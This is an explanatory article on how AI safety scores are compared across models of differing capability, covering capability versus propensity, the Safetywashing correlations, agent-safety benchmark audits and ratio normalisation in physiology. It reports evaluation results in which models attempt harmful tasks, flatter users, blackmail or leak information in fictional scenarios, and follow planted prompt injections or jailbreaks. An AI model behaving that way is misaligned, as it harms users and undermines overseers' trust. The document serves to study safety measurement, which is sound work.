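# Comparing the safety of AI models of different capability: absolute and capability-adjusted measures

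## What is being compared when two models are scored for safety?

AI safety evaluation tests AI models for harmful behaviour. Evaluators give a model requests or situations in which it could do harm, record what it does, and summarise the results as a score that can be compared with other models' scores. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to rank models and to judge whether a new safety technique works. The models in one ranking may differ enormously in ability. A small model that runs on a laptop can rank just above a leading laboratory's best model. A low harm score is then ambiguous, because the model may have declined to do harm or may have tried and lacked the ability to succeed.

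### What a safety score counts

Most safety scores are fractions. The numerator is the number of unsafe outcomes, and the denominator is the number of cases, or another quantity, that the evaluator divides by. A model that is "harmful in 6% of tests" produced six unsafe outcomes for every hundred tests, whatever the tests were. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised test that compares AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% of them rely mainly or wholly on a proportion of yes-or-no outcomes.

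*HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, averages five benchmarks into a single score for each of 24 language models from 2023 and 2024. One benchmark has 100 plainly unsafe prompts, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, and two other language models grade how harmless the answers are. Another, XSTest, mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as the routine programming question "How can I kill a docker process?", so a model loses marks for refusing too much. BBQ, the largest, has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about short passages that invite a social stereotype, and its main metric is the share of correct answers. A model can do badly on BBQ because it is prejudiced or because it misreads the passage, so the average partly reflects general ability, and the calculation doesn't correct for this.

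When evaluators attack a model to test it, they usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial attempts that a judge (a person or another AI model) marks as having produced the unwanted behaviour. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note that researchers use these rates to claim that one system is safer than another, that a safeguard worked, or that one attack method beats another, and they distinguish such claims from the rates themselves. If one attack succeeds 65% of the time and another 40%, the first indisputably succeeded more often in those trials. Concluding that it is the better attack is a further judgement, which depends on whether the rate is a good indicator of what "better" means. Concluding that a model with a lower harm rate is safer requires the same kind of judgement.

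The choice of denominator can greatly change a result. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of AI agents that decide whether to call a tool, Mistral-7B has a harm rate of 100% (95% confidence interval 85.7% to 100%). That rate covers only the 23 harmful requests on which the model called a tool, so it does not measure how often the model made the call.

### Capability, propensity and scale

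Capability is what a model can do when it tries, and evaluators estimate it from the model's success on tasks. Propensity is what a model tends to do when it could act in more than one way. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the contrast in almost the same words. For example, a model may have the capability to write a convincing phishing email, and its propensity is how often it writes one when a user asks.

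Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a propensity to use capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. They define safety more broadly. A safe system is unlikely to cause harm, and that may be simply because it cannot do much. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-5 (2025). GPT-5 is better on any test of coherence or knowledge, but an evaluator may judge it less safe because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not.

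Official guidance now calls for evidence of both capability and propensity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that evaluators draw out a system's dangerous capabilities and also assess its propensity to use them, because the likelihood of harm depends on both. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the European Union's code of practice requires AI providers to consider propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, as well as capabilities. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) also divides safety assessments into those of capability and those of propensity. It disputes that the most common kind of test, which describes a scenario to a model and grades the reply, measures how the model would behave in real use.

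Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the two terms a mathematical form. They borrow from item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that infers a person's ability from the questions the person gets right. For a capability, the probability that a model succeeds on a task is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and more capability never hurts. A propensity can do damage in excess as well as in deficiency, so here they multiply two such curves:

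P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the model's position on a scale such as risk aversion, l and u are the lower and upper ends of the band that suits the task, and A is a constant that makes the peak equal 1. One of their examples is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. A model inside the band takes the 50% chance of $30, which is worth the most on average, while a reckless model takes the 1% chance and a timid one takes the $10. Refusal plausibly has the same shape. XSTest measures whether a model refuses too much, and the 100 unsafe prompts measure whether it refuses too little.

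Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also warn that propensity tests tend to measure capability as well whenever the test situations vary in difficulty. Their own test sets use tasks easy enough that lack of ability should not affect the results. Other researchers use the word "propensity" more loosely. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) measures propensity by the harm score from AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks for AI agents. The score runs from 0 to 1 according to how well the agent carries out the task, so an agent can score low because it is unwilling or because it lacks the skill. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), who built the benchmark, stated in *AgentHarm* that they wanted to measure "propensity and ability" together, and they published refusal rates and scores on harmless versions of the tasks alongside the harm score.

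Scale is the size of a model and of its training. It is an input, while capability is a result, and one can change without the other. The usual measures of scale are the number of parameters, which are the numerical values that training adjusts, and training compute, which is the number of elementary calculations (floating point operations, or FLOP) that training takes. Performance tends to change with scale in regular ways that researchers call scaling laws. Lawmakers use scale as a stand-in for capability. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP.

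### Two agents and two rankings

An invented case shows how far apart capability and propensity can pull a score. Two AI agents each receive the same 100 harmful requests.

| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 40 | 80 |
| Attempted | 60 | 20 |
| Attempted and failed | 54 | 2 |
| Attempted and completed | 6 | 18 |

The weak agent looks safer if we count completed harm, since it completes 6% of the requests and the strong agent completes 18%. The strong agent looks safer if we count attempts, since it attempts 20% and the weak agent attempts 60%. The rankings differ because the completed share is the share of requests the agent attempts multiplied by the share of its attempts that succeed. This is 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06 for the weak agent and 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18 for the strong agent. The strong agent attempts harm a third as often but succeeds nine times as often when it does,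 so it completes three times as much. The weak agent's good result also depends on its low success rate. If an update raised that rate to 90% without changing how often the agent attempts harm, it would complete 54 of the 100 requests.

The 6% and the 18% are absolute measures. An absolute measure is a raw rate, count or total of unsafe behaviour, not adjusted for the model's capability. A capability-adjusted (or capability-normalised) measure removes the effect of capability by conditioning, subtraction, division or a statistical model. Suppose each agent also receives 100 harmless tasks of matching difficulty and refuses none, and the weak agent completes 10 while the strong one completes 90. Dividing completed harmful tasks by completed harmless ones gives 6/10 = 0.6 for the weak agent and 18/90 = 0.2 for the strong one. These ratios rank the agents in the same order as their attempt rates.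 The attempt rate is also a raw rate, but it comes close to measuring propensity because attempting a task takes less skill than completing it.

*SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) tested web-browsing agents built on 2024 models. It gave them 250 harmful tasks, such as posting misinformation on a forum, and 250 harmless tasks with similar wording. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 31.4% of the harmful tasks and Meta's Llama-3.2-90B refused 11.4%, but GPT-4o also completed more of them, 22.8% compared with about 11%. GPT-4o therefore looks safer by refusals and Llama looks safer by completed harm, much as in the invented case. The completion rate also depended on the scoring method. Automatic checks on answers and web pages produced the 22.8% figure for GPT-4o, while a language model that read the transcripts put it at 34.7%.

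Adjusting for capability does not settle which model is safer either. The adjusted score in *SafeArena* is the share of task pairs in which the agent did not complete the harmful task, counting only pairs in which it completed the harmless counterpart. Llama gets 34.0 out of 100 and GPT-4o 31.7, a small lead for the model that refuses less. Dividing the number of harmful tasks completed by the number of harmless tasks completed reverses the order, with about 1.3 for Llama and 0.66 for GPT-4o, where lower is better. Part of the problem is that Llama completed only about 21 of the 250 harmless tasks, so a few cases can shift either of its scores.

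*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) reports a ranking in which restraint plays no part. Coding agents controlled a simulated robot arm on 36 tasks in which following the instructions leads to harm, and human annotators marked each episode as an attack success, a refusal or a failed attempt. No agent refused any task, yet attack success ranged from 72% to 94%. Both the lowest and highest rates came from OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, at low and high reasoning effort respectively. The model's scale was the same in both settings, but it was better able to finish the tasks at high effort. Medium effort gave 75%, a single task more than low effort, so only the jump to high effort carries much weight. If these rates were read as a measure of restraint, the low-effort setting would look the best behaved, although every agent attempted every task.

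### What the comparison is for

Which of the two invented agents is "safer" depends on what the reader wants to know. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists purposes an evaluation may serve, including tracking progress, estimating risks and giving assurance of safety, and notes that a result's meaning can change with the purpose. People who compare models for safety mostly ask one of four questions.

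Some people want to know which model is more dangerous to release. For that purpose, inability is as good as restraint, because both prevent harm. The strong agent is then more dangerous, because it completed 18 requests and the weak agent completed 6. This count leaves out how severe each harm is and how many people will use each agent. In 2025, for example, METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because Opus 4's capabilities were limited. Such a conclusion can't be assumed to hold for a more capable successor.

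Others ask which developer did better at training its model to be safe. The weak agent's inability doesn't count in its developer's favour, since nobody trained it to fail. The relevant evidence is the attempt rates, or an adjusted measure that recovers them, and it favours the strong agent.

To find out whether a safety method worked, a researcher may compare one model before and after applying it. Suppose a new technique cuts the number of harmful requests the strong agent completes from 18 to 6. The agent may now attempt about 7 requests instead of 20, or it may still attempt all 20 but fail at 14 because the technique damaged its skills. The absolute measure is the same in both cases, even though in the second the agent attempts as many harmful requests as before. Some jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) also stop the refusals but leave the model less capable of doing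 the harm, so Andriushchenko and colleagues score how well an agent completes a malicious task as well as whether it refuses.

The last question is whether the field is making progress. Suppose one developer released the weak agent this year and the strong agent next year. Attempts would fall by two thirds, which is evidence that safety training improved, but completed harm would triple, which is evidence that the public is worse off. Trends are especially easy to misread because many safety scores are correlated with general capability, though *PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak correlation between its propensity score and a widely used rating of general language ability.

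Evaluators who want an adjusted figure have six main families of method to choose from:

- A conditional rate covers only the cases that meet a condition, such as tasks the model was able to complete.
- A matched baseline is a harmless task, or an unrestricted version of the same model, that shows what the model could have done.
- A ratio divides a safety score by a measure of capability.
- A residual is the difference between a model's safety score and the score that its capability predicts.
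- A latent-trait model estimates capability and propensity as separate hidden quantities behind the observed results.
- An exposure adjustment divides failures by the number of opportunities for failure, in prompts, tasks, steps, hours or users.

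## How closely do safety scores follow capability?

Adjusting a safety score for capability matters only if capability affects the score. On some tests the most capable models nearly always score best, on others they nearly always score worst, and on many there is no clear pattern. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad attempt to measure this relationship. The title means misrepresenting capability gains as safety progress, intentionally or not.

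### Measuring the capabilities correlation

Ren and colleagues started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that no benchmark would count for more just because its scores were more spread out.

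Next they reduced each row to one number, the model's capability score. A plain average would weight the 12 benchmarks equally. They used the first principal component instead, which is the weighted sum that varies most from model to model. If B_ij is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j, and w_j is the weight of that benchmark, then

capability score of model i = Σ_j w_j · B_ij

where the squares of the weights add up to 1. This single number accounts for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' scores. Mixtral 8x22B, for example, scores 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scores −7.56.

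Finally they compared the order of the models by capability with their order on each safety benchmark, having first turned the safety scores round where necessary so that higher always meant safer. The comparison is a Spearman rank correlation. For n models without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the gap between a model's two ranks. It equals +1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues call the result the capabilities correlation and print it as a percentage, so their 82% is a ρ of 0.82.

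For comparison, they note that mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. Their capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.68 on average. They treat any correlation below 0.40 as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | +0.89 |
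| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives conversational answers that a grader prefers | +0.79 |
| BBQ, clear passages | Answers correctly when the passage settles the question | +0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loan approvals | +0.33 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
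| BBQ, ambiguous passages | Avoids stereotypes when the passage leaves the answer open | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP (three subjects) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks examined tracked capability closely. A developer could expect a better ETHICS or TruthfulQA score just by training a bigger model. Training compute alone predicts those two scores as well as capability does, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.83.

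The strong negative correlation for WMDP is expected, because WMDP tests hazardous knowledge and Ren and colleagues reverse the scores. The sycophancy result is more informative, because nothing in the definition of sycophancy means that capable models must flatter more. The jailbreak correlations of −0.28, −0.31 and −0.43 are weak evidence, and "no clear relation" is a safer reading than "capable models are easier to jailbreak". If two rankings of 26 models were unrelated, ρ would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), or 0.2. The first two correlations are well within two standard deviations of zero, and the third is only just outside.

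Labels were a poor guide to which tests would track capability. The two halves of BBQ, both labelled as measures of bias, have correlations with capability of +0.77 and −0.37. Among the tests labelled "adversarial robustness", an older test of misleading sentences called ANLI has a correlation of +0.82, while the jailbreak tests all have negative correlations. The correlations for two standard measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy differ just as widely. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge follow capability and tests of moral behaviour do not, which fits the contrast between ETHICS and sycophancy. They warn against relying on that distinction without measuring each test.

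### Differential progress

If capability alone can raise a safety score, the score is poor evidence that safety research has achieved anything. Ren and colleagues therefore want to credit only differential progress, meaning safety gains beyond what rising capability would have brought anyway. The argument goes back to *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* by Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), who also co-wrote *Safetywashing* with Ren.

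Hendrycks and Mazeika claim that general capability has mixed effects on safety. A more intelligent model can avoid more accidents, but it can also do more damage if it acts destructively or if someone directs it maliciously. Suppose models B and C both score better than model A on a safety metric. B is otherwise no more capable than A, while C scores better because it is more capable all round. B is clearly an improvement in safety, but C may or may not be, since its extra capability could add risks that the metric doesn't cover. Hendrycks and Mazeika call that extra capability a "capabilities externality" and ask safety researchers to measure and report it alongside the safety gain.

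One example is anomaly detection, in which a model has to notice inputs unlike those it was trained on. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this. But some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy, and these count as differential progress.

A second premise is that capability will advance whatever safety researchers do. Some researchers object that some long-term safety problems can't be studied without more capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that the rest of the field will build those models anyway, and that safety researchers have plenty of neglected problems to work on in the meantime. A reader who thinks capability mostly reduces risk, or that it would stall without safety researchers' help, has less reason to prefer B to C.

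Comparing safety methods on one fixed model would also prevent safetywashing, but Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would keep doing it. Early research on robustness to corrupted images used metrics that controlled for capability, but later work gradually stopped using them. They also criticise Google DeepMind for reporting the clear-passage half of BBQ as a safety result, when the benchmark's creators had presented it as an ordinary question-answering test for comparison with the ambiguous half. They propose building benchmarks that don't track capability and publishing the capabilities correlation of every new benchmark.

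### What the correlation cannot settle

People benefit from a model that repeats fewer misconceptions, whether the improvement comes from safety research or a larger training run. Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but they conclude that safety researchers should leave problems that scale will solve to the people doing the scaling. They add that a better score on one test doesn't necessarily mean lower overall risk, because the growth in capability that raises TruthfulQA scores also increases hazardous knowledge.

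A high capabilities correlation is not enough to distinguish safetywashing from a safety method that has succeeded. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a LessWrong post about the paper, describes the ideal as finding training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. *The Sweet Lesson*, a later post, argues that solutions to AI safety should generally get better with more compute. One of its examples is debate, a method in which two AI assistants argue and a longer argument should give people more confidence in the result. If a method of this kind worked and every developer adopted it, the corresponding safety benchmark would show a high capabilities correlation, and safety research would deserve the credit.

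The correlation also depends on which models are included. In a comment on the post, shash42 argued that the correlation reflects the history of AI development more than the benchmark itself. Newer models are more capable and have usually had more safety training, so capability and safety could rise together without either causing the other. If developers started removing hazardous knowledge from their best models, the WMDP correlation could turn positive with no change to the test. Someone could also deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with extra safety training.

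adamk, one of the paper's authors, largely agreed. The reply says that the correlations are no evidence of an intrinsic or causal link, that they depend on both the models and the capability benchmarks, and that the authors don't claim they will persist in more capable models. It calls them "a practical starting point" for finding the problems that scale won't solve, and suggests that they make most sense among models trained with the same mix of techniques. The post itself gives an example of drift: TruthfulQA seemed less correlated with scale among weaker models than it was by 2024. The authors thought it reasonable to predict the same for sycophancy.

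Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a rank correlation depends only on the order of scores, not the size of the differences between them. A benchmark on which every model scores between 70% and 72% could therefore have a correlation with capability near +1, but developers could not advertise much progress on it. adamk agreed that the spread of scores across models also matters, because a targeted safety method could still produce a gain that stood out on such a benchmark.

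A low correlation also does not show that a test is good, since a benchmark that gave out random scores would have a capabilities correlation near zero. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that safety tests measure what they are named for. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and dropped eight that separated the models poorly or ranked them unreliably. They reasoned that two tests that both measure bias should rank models in similar orders, and that each should agree less well with tests of something else.

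Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models similarly, but safety benchmarks with the same label often didn't. Many pairs of bias tests or of refusal tests had correlations near or below zero. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly correlated with capability tests than with one another, and for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was negative. BBQ accuracy, often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, was more closely correlated with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. In one BBQ question, the model is told only that Maria and John both go to the gym and is asked who is strong, so it may answer "John" because it reasons badly, even if it isn't biased.

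Desai and colleagues also found that the scoring method affected the results. Benchmarks graded by a language model tended to rank models alike even when they were supposed to measure different things, and a shared format predicted agreement better than a shared concept did. A safety test could therefore look independent of capability partly because it is scored differently from the capability tests. The researchers don't treat weak agreement between safety tests as proof of bad design, because a word like "bias" may cover several separate properties. Their main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

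### The 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks

Most of the tests above grade single answers, but *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models that nine developers released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what other agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows malicious instructions planted in the material it reads, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Eighteen models had usable results on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Only five had usable results on AgentDojo, too few to support conclusions.

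One finding needs no statistics. R-Judge's headline score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Of the 571 records, 301 (52.7%) are unsafe. A program that labels every record unsafe has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, from 0.30 to 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labeled 97% of the safe records as safe, but its F1 of 0.702 was barely higher than the program's.

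Whether R-Judge appears to follow capability also depends on which score is used. Wang and colleagues tested the models themselves on general knowledge (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA). F1 and specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly clears, are calculated from the same R-Judge answers. Yet among 20 models, F1 had a correlation of +0.76 with MMLU, and specificity only +0.16.

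That +0.16 had been 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested only their first nine models. Another early result also disappeared as they added models. At seven models, those with high specificity on R-Judge tended to do badly on AgentHarm (ρ = −0.64), which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but at 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Chance variation can explain this spread, since the correlation between two unrelated scores has a standard deviation of 0.41 for seven models and still 0.24 for 18. Models from the same developer also resemble each other, so a panel provides less independent information than the same number of unrelated models would. Leaving out a single developer changed the 18-model correlation to between −0.22 and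 +0.39, depending on the developer.

A model can score well on one safety benchmark and badly on another. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models on GPQA, had the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18 (0.89 out of 1) but the worst specificity on R-Judge (0.04). Its limited capability may have helped its AgentHarm score, but Mistral-Nemo was even weaker on GPQA and scored only 0.35. Across all 18 models, the rank correlation between AgentHarm safety and the published GPQA scores works out to only about +0.12.

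To see what the safety scores add to knowledge of a model's capability, Wang and colleagues averaged the standardised MMLU and GPQA scores and then removed the effect of that average. They converted everything to ranks and fitted a straight line that predicts a model's safety rank from its capability rank. The residual is

e = safety rank − (a + b × capability rank)

where a and b are the intercept and slope of the line. They computed residuals in the same way for an outside result, such as success at ordinary customer-service tasks, and took the Spearman correlation between the two sets.

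Capability alone had a correlation of +0.60 with success at those tasks. After adjusting for capability, the study found no detectable link between any safety score and task success, but with about 20 models it could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.6. One strong link remained after the adjustment, a correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm safety and resistance to jailbreaks (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so this is good evidence that they measure the same thing but little evidence about safety in general.

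Wang and colleagues also compared capability with behaviour in fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral-Large did one or the other in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse (ρ = −0.44). Adding 19 newer models shrank the correlation to −0.16, and among the new models alone it was +0.07. The data are too limited to show that developers had broken the link between capability and bad behaviour. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, and the intervals for both the original and the enlarged panel include zero, so there may have been no link in the first place. For jailbreak resistance, the correlation was positive and rose from +0.08 to +0.34, but the interval for that change also includes zero. Ren and colleagues had found negative correlations for jailbreaks, using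 different models and different attacks.

Differences between developers were clearer. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking 99% of the time, xAI's Grok-4.3 70% and DeepSeek-V3 19%, although the three have nearly the same capability score. After adjustment for capability, the developer accounted for about a third of the variation in models' ranks on these scenarios and more than half on jailbreaks. Among Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, the more capable ones behaved better in the scenarios, while among Mistral's and Qwen's they behaved worse, though each of these correlations is based on four to eight models. The study ran each model once per test. Its capability score covers knowledge but not skill at using tools, so some of the apparent effect of the developer could reflect capability that the score doesn't measure.

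### Evidence from other panels

A public competition also suggests that the developer matters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to attack 13 models with hidden instructions. Attack success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models with higher GPQA scores were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation (−0.31) could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, by contrast, the rate fell from 1.3% for the smallest model to 1.0% for the next and 0.5% for the largest. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability, and say that this agrees with an earlier large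 competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

Gemini 2.5 Pro was an outlier in *PropensityBench* as well. It was among the top models in general language ability and among the worst for choosing harmful actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also rated highly for ability, did much better on safety. Across models, the correlation between the ability rating and safety was only about 0.10. For biological hazards, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that the most capable models often had lower safety scores. However, refusals appeared independent of hazardous knowledge specifically, which suggests that learning dangerous biology doesn't affect a model's tendency to refuse.

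Pooling results across languages can produce a correlation that is weak evidence about models. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages and compared their accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU with attack success rates. Over the 100 combinations of model and language, the correlation was −0.47, so higher accuracy went with fewer successful attacks. After the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, it was −0.03. A model that did better in one language than its own average and the language's average would predict was no safer there. The subtraction also removes the overall differences between models, so the −0.03 is not evidence about whether more capable models are safer overall.

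The range of models in a panel can matter as much as their number. In *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 400 requests for advice from fictional people in constrained situations, such as a stateless person for whom going to the police could mean detention. The fictional people never state the constraint outright, so the model has to infer it. A grading model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on several dimensions, including how well the answer grasped the situation, whether the person could act on the advice, and how safe it would be to follow. Iranmanesh and colleagues call the score for whether the person could act on the advice "Capability", after the economist Amartya Sen's term for what a person is really able to do. It does not measure the model's general ability.

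They conclude that safety does not follow capability, and their comparisons of strong models support this. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on whether people could act on its advice, but 0.09 lower on safety. GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest of all the models on whether people could act on its advice, more than a point above Kimi K2.6, but their safety scores were almost the same, at 3.08 and 3.06.

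Across all 15 models, safety has a rank correlation of about +0.87 with the paper's overall quality score, which leaves out the safety ratings. Among the top eight models by overall quality, the correlation is about +0.15. Most of the agreement comes from the seven weaker models, which rank in almost the same order on both scores. Some of it may also come from the grader, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which marked every dimension and was one of the 15 models tested. The weakest models' advice scored higher for safety than for feasibility, and Iranmanesh and colleagues suggest that thin, generic answers may avoid recommending anything dangerous. A study of leading models alone could reasonably report that safety and quality are nearly unrelated, but that finding would not apply well to a ranking that also includes models small enough to run on a laptop.

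## What have other sciences learned about adjusting for size?

Physiologists compare the hearts of large and small people, and criminologists compare crime in small towns and capital cities. What they measure usually grows with size, so they need to adjust for it. The obvious correction, dividing by size (heart weight per gram of body weight, or crimes per head), often fails and can put two groups in the wrong order. Researchers in these fields have worked out when dividing is safe and what to do when it isn't.

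### When dividing works

Suppose the normal weight of an organ, Y, depends on body size, X, like this:

Y = 20 + 0.5X

An animal of size 40 should have an organ that weighs 40, and an animal of size 100 should have one that weighs 70. If they do, both are exactly normal. But Y/X is 1.0 for the small animal and 0.7 for the large one, so anyone comparing the ratios would conclude that the large animal's organ is 30% too light. Kaiyala (2014), in *Mathematical Model for the Contribution of Individual Organs to Non-Zero Y-Intercepts*, gives the general reason. Dividing a straight line a + bX by X leaves

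Y/X = b + a/X

The term a/X gets closer to zero as X grows, so the ratio still depends on size unless a is zero. In that case, the line passes through the origin and Y is proportional to X. If a is positive, larger animals have lower ratios, and if a is negative, they have higher ones.

Kaiyala credits this point to the growth researcher J. M. Tanner, who published it in *Fallacy of per-weight and per-surface area standards* (1949). In a companion paper, *The Construction of Normal Standards for Cardiac Output in Man* (1949), Tanner showed what the mistake could do to patients. Doctors judged the heart's output by dividing it by the patient's weight or surface area. Tanner measured stroke volume, the amount of blood the heart pumps in one beat, in 50 healthy young men. They weighed 70.3 kg on average and had an average stroke volume of 102 ml, so a per-weight standard expects 1.45 ml for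 every kilogram. The line that best fitted the data was much flatter:

stroke volume (ml) = 79.5 + 0.32 × weight (kg)

For a man of 90 kg, the per-weight standard gives a "normal" volume of 131 ml and the line gives 108 ml. The standard is about 20% too high, so a healthy heavy man can look ill. For light men, the standard is too low. The lightest man in the sample weighed 48.2 kg and had a stroke volume of 85 ml, which is 22% above the per-weight standard but 10% below the line. Abnormal output can be the first sign of heart disease, so errors of this size could lead doctors to miss the disease.

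Tanner proposed comparing each patient's measurement with the value that the line predicts for a healthy person of the same weight. The prediction can also account for age, sex and heart rate. Doctors can choose the rate of false alarms, for example by setting limits that only one healthy man in 20 falls outside.

### Ratios that share a denominator

Karl Pearson, one of the founders of modern statistics, had described a related problem in 1896. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* explains it with bones. Someone measures three bones from each of many skeletons, then shuffles the measurements and groups them in threes at random, so that the measurements in each group are unrelated. If they then divide the first and second measurements in each group by the third, the two ratios will still have a correlation of nearly 0.5.

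The shared denominator causes this. When the third bone happens to be short, both ratios are high, and when it is long both are low. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the standard deviations of the three bones, each as a fraction of the bone's average length, and these fractions are small, the correlation between the ratios is roughly

v₃² / √((v₁² + v₃²)(v₂² + v₃²))

When all three bones vary equally, this correlation is v²/(2v²), or 0.5. It approaches 1 when the third bone varies much more than the other two. Pearson called the result "spurious correlation".

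Yule points out in *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* that absolute measurements can be spuriously correlated too. This happens when causes act on the ratios and the ratios are unrelated, because multiplying them by a common size makes the resulting absolute measurements correlate. Which correlation is misleading therefore depends on whether the causes determine the ratios or the absolute values, and we can't tell which from the correlations alone.

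Kronmal (1993), in *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited*, noted that researchers had largely ignored warnings from Pearson, Tanner and the statistician Jerzy Neyman. Ratio standards were still routine in heart research more than thirty years later.

### The hearts of 25,000 mice

An enlarged heart can be a sign of disease, but a big mouse may have a big heart without being ill. Researchers therefore usually divide a mouse's heart weight by its body weight or by the length of its shin bone. Oestereicher, da Silva-Buttkus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking ratio-based normalization towards model-based approaches in heart weight analysis*, checked whether dividing in this way is justified. They used records of 25,327 healthy mice of one inbred strain from eight research centres. Most were about 16 weeks old and the rest about 60 weeks.

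Heart weight was only weakly related to body weight. The correlation was 0.21 in both young females and young males, 0.26 in old females and −0.07 in old males. Heart weight's correlation with shin length ranged from −0.12 to 0.06. Inbred mice of the same sex and age don't differ much in size, and differences between the centres add noise, so these figures don't mean that heart and body size are unrelated in mammals generally. But researchers often compare mice like these, and in such mice the ratio of heart weight to body weight varies largely because body weight does.

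The study's averages show how the ratio alone could make it seem that hearts shrink with age. Between 16 and 60 weeks, the average male heart grew by 22%, from 139.5 mg to 169.8 mg, while average body weight rose by 51%, from 29.4 g to 44.4 g. Heart weight per gram of body weight therefore fell by 19%, from 4.7 mg to 3.8 mg.

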